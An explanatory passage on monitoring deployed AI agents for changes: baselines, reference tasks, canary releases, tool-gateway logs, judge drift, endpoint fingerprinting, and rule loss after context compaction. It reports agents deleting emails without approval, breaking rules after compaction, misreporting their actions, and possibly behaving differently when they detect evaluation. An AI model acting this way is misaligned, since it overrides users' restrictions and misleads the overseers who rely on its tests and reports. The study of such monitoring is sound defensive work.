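For the model's side of a conversation, S is the prompt it received, A is its response and S′ is the next prompt. The denominator is the uncertainty about the next prompt once S is known, and the numerator is the part of that uncertainty that the response removes. The value is 0 if the response removes none of it and 1 if it removes all of it. When Hafez and colleagues swapped each message for one from another turn of the same conversation, the median value fell by 87–92%, depending on how they chose the substitute, so the measure does depend on whether messages belong together. But it was clearly above chance on both sides in only 24 of 58 conversations between a person and a model, and all 58 came from the same person. The logs contained no known handover fault,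 and Hafez and colleagues say that they did not test an alarm threshold, a false-alarm rate or a detection delay.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data to establish a baseline for each agent. The measures it names are the number of reasoning steps, the choice of tools, how often the agent hands cases to people, the completion rate and the spread of confidence scores. Response times and error rates are not enough, because an agent can respond quickly and without technical errors while making worse decisions.

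Each baseline should record the version identifiers of its runs. Otherwise, software may average runs from before and after a change of instructions, producing a baseline that describes neither version. When a new version goes live, the deployer starts a new baseline and compares it with the old one. Dubey's monitor raised a burst of false alarms after a switch of model, which shows what can happen when the old baseline stays in use after the version changes.

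It is harder to decide whether the baseline should be fixed or rolling. A fixed baseline stays as it was when someone approved it, while a rolling one always covers the most recent period, such as the previous week. AWS recommends rolling baselines, weekly for agents that engineers change often and monthly or longer for stable ones. It argues that normal behaviour shifts as an agent matures, so a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

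A rolling baseline can miss slow drift. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 1,000 cases a day and passes 10% of them to employees, and this share then rises by 0.2 percentage points every week. A weekly figure based on 7,000 runs has a standard error (its typical random variation) of 0.36 points, and the difference between two such weeks has a standard error of 0.51 points. An alarm limit of three standard errors is therefore about 1.5 points. The fixed baseline covers four weeks, or 28,000 runs, so it is less noisy and the limit falls to about 1.2 points.

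| Weeks of drift | Share passed to employees | Change from previous week | Change from fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 6 | 11.2% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 26 | 15.2% | 0.2 points | 5.2 points |
| 52 | 20.4% | 0.2 points | 10.4 points |
| **Alarm limit** | | **about 1.5 points** | **about 1.2 points** |

The fixed baseline reaches its limit in about six weeks. Drift alone never pushes the weekly rolling comparison past its limit, although the share has doubled by the end of the year. Random variation might do so in some week, but that is hardly more likely than with no drift. A rolling window of four weeks does somewhat better, because the current week then differs from the window's average by 0.5 points, and chance pushes the difference past the limit in roughly one week in 25 at first. AWS lists a slowly rising rate of handovers among the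 changes its approach should catch, but a rolling baseline with a short enough window would rise along with the rate and hide the change.

A rolling baseline can also hide a sudden change. If the share jumps from 10% to 13% and nobody acts on the alarm, 13% becomes the baseline a week later and the alarm stops, even though the share hasn't come back down.

Rolling and fixed baselines work well together. A rolling baseline suits sudden changes in live traffic, where seasons and new products would soon make a fixed one useless. A fixed baseline suits slow changes, especially on reference inputs, where the mix of requests never varies. A person should approve each reset of the fixed baseline, and the deployer should keep the old ones. Without them, a series of approved resets can hide a slow decline, just as a rolling baseline can. Ten releases, each half a point worse than the last, could all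 pass and leave the agent five points worse. Comparing every release with one from a year earlier, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

In AWS's maturity levels for agent monitoring, teams start collecting baselines at one level, and at the next they determine whether a change comes from a shift in requests or a decline in the agent's work.

### Reference tasks through the whole agent

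AWS re:Post's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* recommends running evaluations on a schedule to detect changes caused by model updates before customers report them. If the shop sends its 50 invented refund requests a day through the whole harness, using a dummy payment account, it can also detect a faulty edit to the instructions or a tool that the harness no longer offers.

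Changes can be detected much sooner on borderline tasks than on clear-cut ones. At 50 runs a day, a doubling from 2% to 4% takes over three weeks to detect. On requests where the unchanged assistant pays about half the time, a rise from 50% to 70% takes about 110 runs by the delay formula, or a little over two days. The set should still include some clear-cut cases, since a change there would be more serious.

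Running the same tasks in several ways helps to locate the cause of a change. The shop can run each task once with an empty memory and once with a copy of today's memory. If only the runs with today's memory have changed, the notes caused the change. The shop can also run the tasks once with recorded tool results and once with live ones. The courier's reworded tracking page would affect only the runs with live results. If the answers have changed even with empty memory and recorded results, the remaining possible causes are the harness and the model, and the version identifiers show whether the harness has changed.

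An agent might also treat reference tasks differently from real requests. Rao and colleagues point to cases where models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. The invented customers in reference tasks should therefore write like real ones, with order numbers in the usual format and occasional spelling mistakes.

### Canary releases

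In a canary release, a router in front of the agent decides which customers get the new version. It usually chooses by a hash of the customer number, so that a customer who writes twice gets the same version both times. Each record includes the agent's version, and software compares the two groups before more customers get the new one. The deployer can then see the effects of its own changes to instructions, settings, tools or the choice of model while most customers still have the old version.

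A short canary release detects only large effects because the new version gets so few runs. If the new version doubles the rate of forbidden refunds, it should make about four in a day of 100 runs, but an unchanged version would make four or more on about one day in seven. A fault that affects only long sessions or a few customers can easily go undetected in both a canary release and a set of reference tasks.

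If both versions write to the same memory store, the old version will read notes that the new one wrote, and the two groups will become more alike. Separate stores prevent this, but a fault that depends on months of accumulated notes will still not appear in a comparison that lasts a few days. To look for such faults, the deployer can leave a small share of customers on the old version for several months after the release, but must then maintain both versions.

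### Records that do not depend on the agent

An agent's own account of its work can be wrong. The assistant might tell a customer that it has passed the case to an employee when it has actually paid the refund or done nothing. The harness trace is better evidence, but it also has gaps. If the assistant writes and runs a program, the trace may show only that the program ran, not which files it deleted.

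A tool gateway is a separate service that every tool call must pass through. It records who made the call, the arguments, the result and the time in a log that the agent cannot write to. For agents that run code, the operating system can log the files they open, the programs they start and the network connections they make. A business that bought a finished agent and cannot see inside its harness can still obtain both kinds of record.

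According to the trade publication TechInformed, the six cybersecurity agencies similarly tell operators in their joint guidance to monitor all of an agent's operations, including tool calls, memory interactions and internal reasoning, and to watch for drift. They also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to cross-check the agent's reports against system logs.

Contradictions between the assistant's final messages and the gateway's log make a good signal because they are normally rare. If they rise from 0.1% to 2% of final messages, the delay formula gives about 220 runs before an alarm. A rise in forbidden refunds from 2% to 4% takes five times as long to detect, although the increase in percentage points is about the same. Gateway records don't help detect changes that involve no action, such as ruder replies or bad advice on descaling a kettle.

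### Scoring traces, and checking the scorer

A person or a program has to identify the bad runs. Code can do this wherever the shop can state an exact rule, such as no refunds more than 30 days after delivery. Such a check needs little enough computation to run on every trace and always gives the same result for the same trace, but it catches only the faults that somebody thought of.

For vaguer questions, such as whether the assistant made a promise the shop cannot keep, AWS re:Post suggests using a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the trace and a list of criteria, and returns a score with a short explanation. OpenTelemetry has defined a standard record for such scores, but Wang stresses that it does not do the scoring.

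The judge itself can change, as it did in Li's experiments. The shop can detect this by applying his method to whole traces. It keeps a fixed set of traces that its staff have already scored and has the judge rescore them regularly. A lasting change in the judge's scores must come from the judge, its instructions or the software that presents the traces to it.

Suppose the judge originally marked 10 of 200 frozen traces as bad, and this week it marks 18. Since the traces are the same, the useful figure is the number of verdicts that changed. Nine went from good to bad and one from bad to good. If the changes were random, each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in fifty, so the judge has probably become stricter. If the share of live runs marked as bad has also risen from 5% to 9%, the shop has little reason to blame its assistant,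 because the share of frozen traces marked as bad rose by the same amount.

However, the frozen set of old traces contains no examples of new behaviour. If the assistant starts offering vouchers instead of refunds, for example, staff would not notice a shift in how the judge scores vouchers. They therefore need to add newly scored traces from time to time and keep the original ones as a separate group.

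### Alarms with an owner, a rollback and a deadline

AWS suggests that unusual response times or error rates should start an automated investigation, unusual behaviour should go to a person for review, and anything that looks like a security problem should go straight to the people responsible for security. If all alarms arrive in one queue with the same urgency, staff begin to ignore them.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends automatically revoking an agent's credentials within minutes if it may be doing harm, after saving the evidence investigators will need. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends the ability to return to any earlier version within minutes, and claims that teams without it spend hours debugging under pressure. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored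 to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* adds that quality alarms should trigger a rollback automatically, and that teams should test this by deliberately setting off an alarm.

A rollback reverses only what the deployer controls. It cannot restore weights that the provider has replaced, unless the provider still offers the old version under its own name, and it cannot recover refunds the assistant has already paid. Notes that a faulty version wrote remain in memory after the shop restores the old instructions, so the shop also has to restore an earlier copy of the memory. Where no rollback is possible, the remaining option is to narrow what the agent may do, for example by sending all refund cases to employees.

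How soon someone must act on an alarm can matter more than how quickly the monitor raises it. Once the rate of forbidden refunds has doubled, the assistant makes about 40 of them a day. If the monitor raises an alarm after a day but the responsible employee reads alarms only on Mondays, the alarm waits another three and a half days on average. In that time the assistant makes about 140 forbidden refunds, 70 more than it would have made before the change. One remedy is a default action. If the named owner has not decided what to do within four hours, software restricts the assistant until somebody decides.

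### Which feature exposes which change

A deployer needs both features that show a component has changed and features that show the agent's behaviour has changed, so that they can connect a change in behaviour with its cause.

| Feature | Model or its servers | Harness and settings | Stored memory | Outside tools | Users' requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers | Only if the model's name changes | Change visible on the first run | Change visible if each state has a version | No | No |
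| Structured traces | Indirect signs, such as token counts | Altered steps | Notes used, if recorded | Calls and results, if recorded | Altered requests, if recorded |
| Baselines tied to versions | Effect, after enough runs | Effect, after enough runs | Slow effects need a fixed baseline | Effect, after enough runs | Shift in the mix, if grouped by task |
| Reference tasks | Effect | Effect | Only with a copy of live memory | Only with live tools | No |
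| Canary release | Only for a switch the deployer makes | Effect, before full release | Rarely | No | No |
| Gateway or system records | Altered actions | Altered actions | Altered actions | Calls and results | Altered actions |
| Scoring of traces | Altered quality | Altered quality | Altered quality | Altered quality | Altered quality |
| Alarm with rollback | Reversible only if the old version is available | Reversible | Reversible from saved copies | Not reversible | Not reversible |

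The column for the model and its servers has the fewest direct records. If the provider changes something without announcing it, the deployer can detect the change only through its effects, so reference tasks matter most there.

### Whether anyone has tested the advice

The recommendations rest mostly on professional judgement, although several parts have some experimental or theoretical support. Li tested frozen reference items with known changes to the judge, and the statistics of fixed and rolling baselines follow from probability theory. AWS gives no trial, detection delay or false-alarm rate for its advice on baselines or configuration drift. It rates the risk of ignoring either piece of advice as "high" without saying how it measured that risk, and it sells the monitoring services it recommends.

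Rao and colleagues, who reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as "nascent". One participant asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Another complained that metrics are calculated differently for every use case, which makes it hard to build common tools. Rao and colleagues also cite a suggestion by Kemell and colleagues that useful methods may already exist in research under other names.

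A direct test of whether these records help would not be hard to design. Researchers could give two teams the same agent but only one team the records, change a setting or a model without warning, and time how long each team took to find the cause. No one appears to have published such a trial.

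## Laboratory tests: querying the model with fixed inputs

If a provider replaces a model without changing its name, the deployer can find out only by querying the model and examining its replies. Researchers have developed several ways to do this with fixed inputs. They test these methods by deliberately altering a model, so they know whether each alarm is correct. The methods differ mainly in how much output they use, from thousands of full replies to the probabilities for a single token.

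### Comparing whole answers

The most obvious method is to ask the model test questions and grade the answers. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this with releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several months apart, and found that the later releases did better on some tasks and worse on others. Their study made many developers aware of the problem, but it was not a monitoring method. Chauvin and colleagues point out that it took thousands of queries and compared releases that were openly labelled as different versions. A later project, DailyBench, asked five models benchmark questions four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

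*You've Changed* describes a method that doesn't require grading the model's outputs. The researchers had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as length and emotional tone. They compared each feature across two sets of texts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. If 40% of the old texts but 55% of the new ones are shorter than 200 words, for example, the gap at that length is 15 points. The test computes how likely a largest gap of at least the observed size would be if one model had written both sets.

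A provider may move customers to a new model gradually, so one sample can contain texts from both. To imitate this, the researchers mixed the output of two OpenAI models in varying proportions. With 11,000 texts in each sample, a test of word count alone detected a three-percentage-point difference in the mix in 97% of comparisons, but never a two-point difference. With 22,000 texts, it detected a two-point difference in 84% of comparisons. The newer model's 22,000 texts contained about six million tokens, which would cost roughly $75 at $12 per million, so few deployers could afford to run such a test every hour.

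The same researchers also added a line to the instructions of Llama 3 70B, telling it to be the "darkest and saddest" model ever. Over 3,000 book reviews, average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. Telling the model to be the brightest and happiest ever also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test detected both changes, but because both lowered the average, the direction of the shift did not show which instruction had been added.

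Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, needed far fewer texts because they compared replies token by token. They gave a model 25 prompts, each asking it to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and cut off every reply at 50 tokens. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions where both have the same token. The distance between the old and new versions is

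distance = (average similarity among old replies) + (average similarity among new replies) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new replies).

Suppose two replies from the same version agree at 20 positions on average, but a reply from the old version and one from the new agree at only 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. It would be close to zero if nothing had changed. A permutation test checks whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance. Software pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes the distance, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the result counts as a change.

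With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77% across the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried. These included quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and watermarking, which marks the model's text so that software can later recognise it. The test was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected further training on computer code more than half the time after just 42 training steps, although all its prompts came from Wikipedia. Test prompts therefore need not relate to the subject of the new training, which suggests that a very short, arbitrary prompt might be enough.

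### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues shortened the query to a one-letter prompt and a one-token reply. Some endpoints return log probabilities (logprobs) with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the most likely next tokens, so a probability of 0.5 has a logprob of −0.69. Logprobs contain much more information than the returned token, which is one random draw from the distribution they describe.

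The monitor sends the letter "x", requests a single token of output, and keeps the logprobs of the top 5 to 20 candidates. It does this N times in an earlier window and N times in a later one. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the monitor assigns it the lowest logprob in that list, because its true value cannot be higher. The monitor then averages each token's logprob within each window and computes

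S = (1/m) × Σ |average in earlier window − average in later window|, summed over all m tokens that appeared.

Suppose three tokens appear, with averages of −0.50, −1.40 and −2.10 in the earlier window and −0.58, −1.25 and −2.20 in the later one. The differences are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.10, so S = 0.11. The next step is a permutation test, as in model equality testing. If 4 of 1,000 random splits of the pooled replies give an S of 0.11 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the endpoint has probably changed.

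The monitor needs averages because logprobs fluctuate even when the model stays the same. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, each token's logprob fluctuated around its average. The main cause is variation in the number of requests that a server processes together, which was also behind the 80 different texts about Richard Feynman. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that this number determines how the processor splits long sums into blocks, and therefore where it rounds. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if it adds from left to right, since 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' observation that servers with ordinary processors have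 the same problem as those with graphics processors. Providers also send successive requests to different machines, which adds variation.

The main obstacle to logprob tracking is that many endpoints don't return logprobs. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, only 164 (23%) did. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own endpoint. This makes each query more expensive but does not prevent the test.

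### The TinyChange benchmark

To find out how small a change each method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark. It contains 290 variants, 58 for each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some variants on between 1 and 512 real chat conversations, one per training step. In others, they set a fraction of the weights to zero or added random noise to all of them. During the logprob tests, they mixed the test queries with unrelated requests to reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server.

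They compared logprob tracking with model equality testing and with a small knowledge test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Each comparison used ten replies per prompt from each version.

| Method | Input | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | One letter | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Knowledge test | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 texts to continue | 0.670 | $146 |

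An AUC of 0.915 means that a comparison with an altered model gives a higher S than a comparison of the original with itself about 91.5% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for logprob tracking (0.864–0.958) and the knowledge test (0.802–0.944) overlap, so the difference in accuracy between them is uncertain, although the difference in cost is clear. The overall averages combine easy and hard cases, since some variants have lost most of their weights. Logprob tracking has a clearer advantage on small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of the weights were missing, while the knowledge test reached that level at about 6% and model equality testing at half.

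The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one request per prompt per hour. At that rate, which costs $0.14 a year, collecting ten new replies takes ten hours. Sending ten requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year and could reveal a change within an hour.

A working monitor also needs a threshold, which the AUC does not provide. An hourly test at the 5% level would give about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues used a far stricter rule to monitor commercial endpoints. They compared adjacent windows of 24 hourly replies and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. One training step would hardly change them that much, so the sensitivity measured in the laboratory does not apply to this rule. Chauvin and colleagues suggest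 CUSUM as an alternative but did not test it.

All the methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA moved the weights of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. One step of ordinary fine-tuning moved them by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and one LoRA step by 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,000 times less. Even 256 LoRA steps moved them only about as far as one ordinary step.

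The limited rank of LoRA updates explains this. Any change to a matrix of weights is a sum of independent components with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and its total size is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). A LoRA update of rank 8, as in this experiment, has at most eight components. Even if these exactly match the eight strongest components of an ordinary update, the LoRA update is smaller because it lacks the rest. However, TinyChange uses the same very low learning rate for both kinds of training. Engineers usually choose a higher rate for LoRA, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect than these.

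### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) proposes black-box border input tracking (B3IT) for endpoints that return only text. The method relies on prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability.

A model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens matter, with logits z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first at temperature T is

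p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T)).

When the logits are equal, p is 0.5 at any temperature. Suppose a small update raises z₁ by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 0.5025, and it would take hundreds of thousands of replies to detect the change reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises to 0.99995, and a handful of replies is enough. But if the first token's logit had already been a full point higher than the other, that token would have appeared every time at the low temperature both before and after the update, so the change would go undetected.

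The general result describes how strongly a small change to the weights stands out from the randomness of the replies. For two tokens, this signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is given by

SNR² = p(1 − p) × d² / T²,

where d is the rate at which the change pushes the two logits apart. Let k be the number of tokens that share the highest logit. As T approaches zero,

- if k = 1, SNR² → 0;
- if k ≥ 2, SNR² → ∞, for almost every possible change to the weights.

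As the temperature T approaches zero, the signal disappears if one output is clearly the most likely, because p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows. If two outputs tie for most likely, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter while 1/T² grows without limit. Chauvin and colleagues call this abrupt switch between undetectable and detectable a phase transition.

Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur, because logits can take any value. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to fluctuations caused by other requests. The noise that makes logprob tracking harder therefore helps to create border inputs. If a provider made its servers perfectly repeatable, border inputs would disappear, because the same prompt would always produce the same token at temperature zero. A monitor would hardly need them then, since any different token would prove that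 something had changed.

To find border inputs, the monitor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This search found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The monitor then sends each kept prompt 50 times to record which tokens normally appear. At each later check, it sends the prompt three more times. In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of replies but not the other.

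That simple test would often raise false alarms. If an unchanged model is equally likely to reply "Yes" or "No", three replies all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. The 50 reference replies almost certainly contain both tokens, so a quarter of checks would raise a false alarm. With five such prompts, and an alarm if any of them shows a mismatch, the rate rises to 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%.

The practical version of B3IT therefore computes the total variation distance for each prompt and averages the results. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares. If two tokens are evenly tied, three identical replies give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. The average over five prompts reaches 0.5 only if every prompt gives three identical replies, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000.

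At one check an hour, this still means eight or nine false alarms a year. Requiring two such results in a row would reduce them to about one in 120 years, provided that the ties are even and the checks independent. Neither condition is certain. With an 80/20 split, three replies agree 52% of the time, and requests sent in quick succession may meet the same server load. Chauvin and colleagues checked live endpoints once a day and, to confirm a change, required the average to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. This filters out brief disturbances but delays confirmation of a real change by several days.

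In laboratory tests on nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.2 a year, which pays for a complete check of 15 requests every hour. Model equality testing, adapted to temperature zero, scored 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. For models changed by a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. Logprob tracking did slightly better than B3IT in the same experiment. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier table because they come from different models and a wider range of alterations. Neither study shows that the methods are as sensitive on the much larger models that commercial agents generally use.

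Border inputs for one model are rarely border inputs for another, so the monitor may have to search for new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by using the same prompts for every model. Its Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests per check, converts the replies into lists of numbers that represent their content, and compares these with a baseline. It uses an anytime-valid test to add up the evidence from successive checks.

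Leshin and colleagues ran their monitor hourly on models they hosted themselves. When they switched to another model family, a newer version, different serving software or quantized weights, the monitor detected the change at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They were evaluating their own tool, tested only five types of change and did not report a long-run false-alarm rate.

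### What an alarm leaves unexplained

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change, because new weights, new serving software and a different graphics processor can all shift the same numbers. The logprob study argues that providers should disclose any systematic change, since any of them can affect reproducibility. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment, but an alarm after every hardware replacement would soon become a nuisance for the shop, since most such changes probably don't affect refunds.

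A test that finds no difference also has limits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers of model access, cautions that passing the test does not certify that a reseller supplies the genuine model. The test covers only the prompts in the sample. Tests that use only the first token could also miss a change by the provider that makes a model end its answers sooner without affecting how they begin. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare, but a change in the length of an agent's reasoning can matter a great deal. Two of the endpoints in the B3IT study hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token of that reasoning.

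A single-letter prompt sent straight to the endpoint also bypasses the harness, so the reply to "x" stays the same if an engineer deletes the refund limit from the assistant's instructions. The test also misses changes to instructions that another company adds. Three times in 2025, altered system prompts affected users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. A monitor on xAI's developer endpoint would probably have missed these changes if the prompts were used only on X.

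A cheap endpoint test is therefore most useful for triggering a more relevant test. The shop's 110 runs of borderline refund requests take over two days at the usual daily rate. If the endpoint test raises an alarm at 9 a.m., the shop can do all 110 runs at once and know before noon whether its assistant now handles refunds differently.

### When the provider or the model recognises the test

A provider could evade monitoring by identifying the test queries and answering them with the old model or with stored replies. A lone "x" sent every hour is easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues argue that evasion would be risky, because inconsistencies could show up elsewhere and being caught would harm the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. A deployer can make evasion harder by varying the timing of queries and keeping several prompts in reserve.

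The model might also recognise a test. This probably matters little for a one-letter prompt, because the monitor looks only at the first token and the model can't write out any reasoning before it. If the weights change, the probabilities usually change too, whether or not the input resembles a test. Longer reference tasks, such as the shop's invented refund requests, are more exposed to the problem Rao and colleagues raised, that a model may follow the rules more carefully when it detects an evaluation than it would with real customers.

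If the model recognises the reference tasks as tests equally well before and after an update, the shop can still detect changes that affect the model's behaviour both in tests and in live use. But the shop will miss an update that makes the model careless only with real customers. An update could also make the model better at recognising tests. The shop might then see forbidden refunds fall from 2% to 1% on the reference tasks and record an improvement, even though the rate in live use was still 2%.

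The tests described above used short prompts instead of agent tasks, so they do not show how large this effect is. The shop can look for it by comparing results on its reference tasks with results on live requests of the same type. If the results used to be similar and now differ, the model may be treating the two differently, or the live requests may have changed. Replaying old customer messages, with names and order numbers replaced, would help distinguish these explanations, because the messages stay fixed but come from real customers and should contain fewer signs of a test.

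## Laboratory tests and simulations: drift within long sessions and stored memory

Endpoint tests begin with an empty conversation, but a working agent is usually in the middle of a job. Its context, the text the model receives, therefore also contains earlier messages, tool results and notes from memory. The probability that the agent takes action y on task x in context c is B(y | x, c), so its behaviour can change when c changes, even if the weights, instructions and code stay the same.

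Version hashes and endpoint tests do not detect changes in an agent's context. The context can grow until an instruction from the morning is 100,000 tokens behind the current step. The harness may leave out a rule when it shortens the context. The agent may load a misleading note from memory, or another agent may add text that contains mistakes.

### Compaction and lost constraints

In context compaction, the harness usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, then deletes the original text and continues from the summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now do this routinely and well before the context is full, because models tend to perform worse as their input grows.

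Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether an agent still follows a user's restrictions after its context is compacted. The study followed press reports that an agent had deleted the emails of an AI alignment director at Meta. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails and asked it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. The agent deleted no emails in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards.

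The summary kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent made unapproved deletions in 28 (37%) of the 75 sessions that lost the restriction, and in 2 (8%) of the 25 that kept it. Even when the script repeated the restriction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a larger experiment with seven models and nine tasks. Each session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work followed until the harness compacted the context, and the agent then received a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, so no judge model was needed. No model broke a rule while the full context was in place. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of runs, ranging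 from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen also had a language model judge whether the rule had survived compaction in runs from five models, and some of those runs included an attempt to manipulate the summary. The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it had been lost, almost the same share as in the inbox experiment.

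Chen tested whether GLM-5.1 broke the rule because it was missing from the context or because the context was long. The model never broke the rule when given an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens that included it. With a summary that left the rule out, the model broke it in 60% of runs, and in none once the rule was put back. Deleting the rule therefore caused the violations in this test, although 5,900 tokens is short compared with a real working session.

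Chen then had one model write the summary and another continue the work, and ran each pair 15 times. The figures show how often the agent broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came mostly from its own summaries, since it broke the rule in over half of runs when it worked from summaries it had not written. A deployer who moves summarising to a cheaper model can change the agent's behaviour, even if the main model stays the same. The version identifiers in each trace should therefore include the summarising model's name and the wording of its prompt.

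Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as a spending limit or an approved server region, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of widely shared safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. Models often refuse to break these norms because of their training. A deployer who tests only for obvious dangers will miss violations of company rules like the shop's on refunds.

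Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, so the 30% is not an estimate for live systems. With a 300-word limit, 88% of summaries kept the rule and agents broke it in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, 23% of summaries kept the rule and agents broke it in 28% of runs. Repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger agents on longer jobs. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch, and the first message contains three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no submission derived from the original. On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a lost rule does not return. Rules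 were lost even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to provide constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

The loss of the rules barely showed in task scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, so a monitor that tracked only task success would have missed the loss. The experiment does not show that losing the rules made agents cheat, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

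The same researchers also examined 44 real programming sessions in which users had given 269 constraints. The next summary of the conversation kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the descriptions of what to build, 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of the instructions on what to leave alone. An agent can reread its own files to see what it is building, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payments folder" may exist only in the conversation.

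Wang and colleagues found that far fewer constraints survived in their main benchmark, where compaction methods kept an average of 17%. They put a single constraint into about 100,000 tokens of mostly stitched-together conversations, used mainly small open models, and included two methods that don't write summaries and kept practically nothing. With a context of 10,000 tokens, about 90% of constraints survived on one dataset. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the dataset and prompt. Because results vary this much, a deployer has to measure the loss in its own harness.

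### Goal drift while the instruction is still visible

An agent can also depart from an instruction that is still in its context. Researchers call this goal drift, and much of the recent work on it uses a trading simulation from May 2025. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave an agent a goal such as minimising the emissions of a share portfolio, and then sent it news and emails that favoured profit. Their score compares runs with and without this pressure:

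drift = share of budget spent on the goal without pressure − share spent on it with pressure

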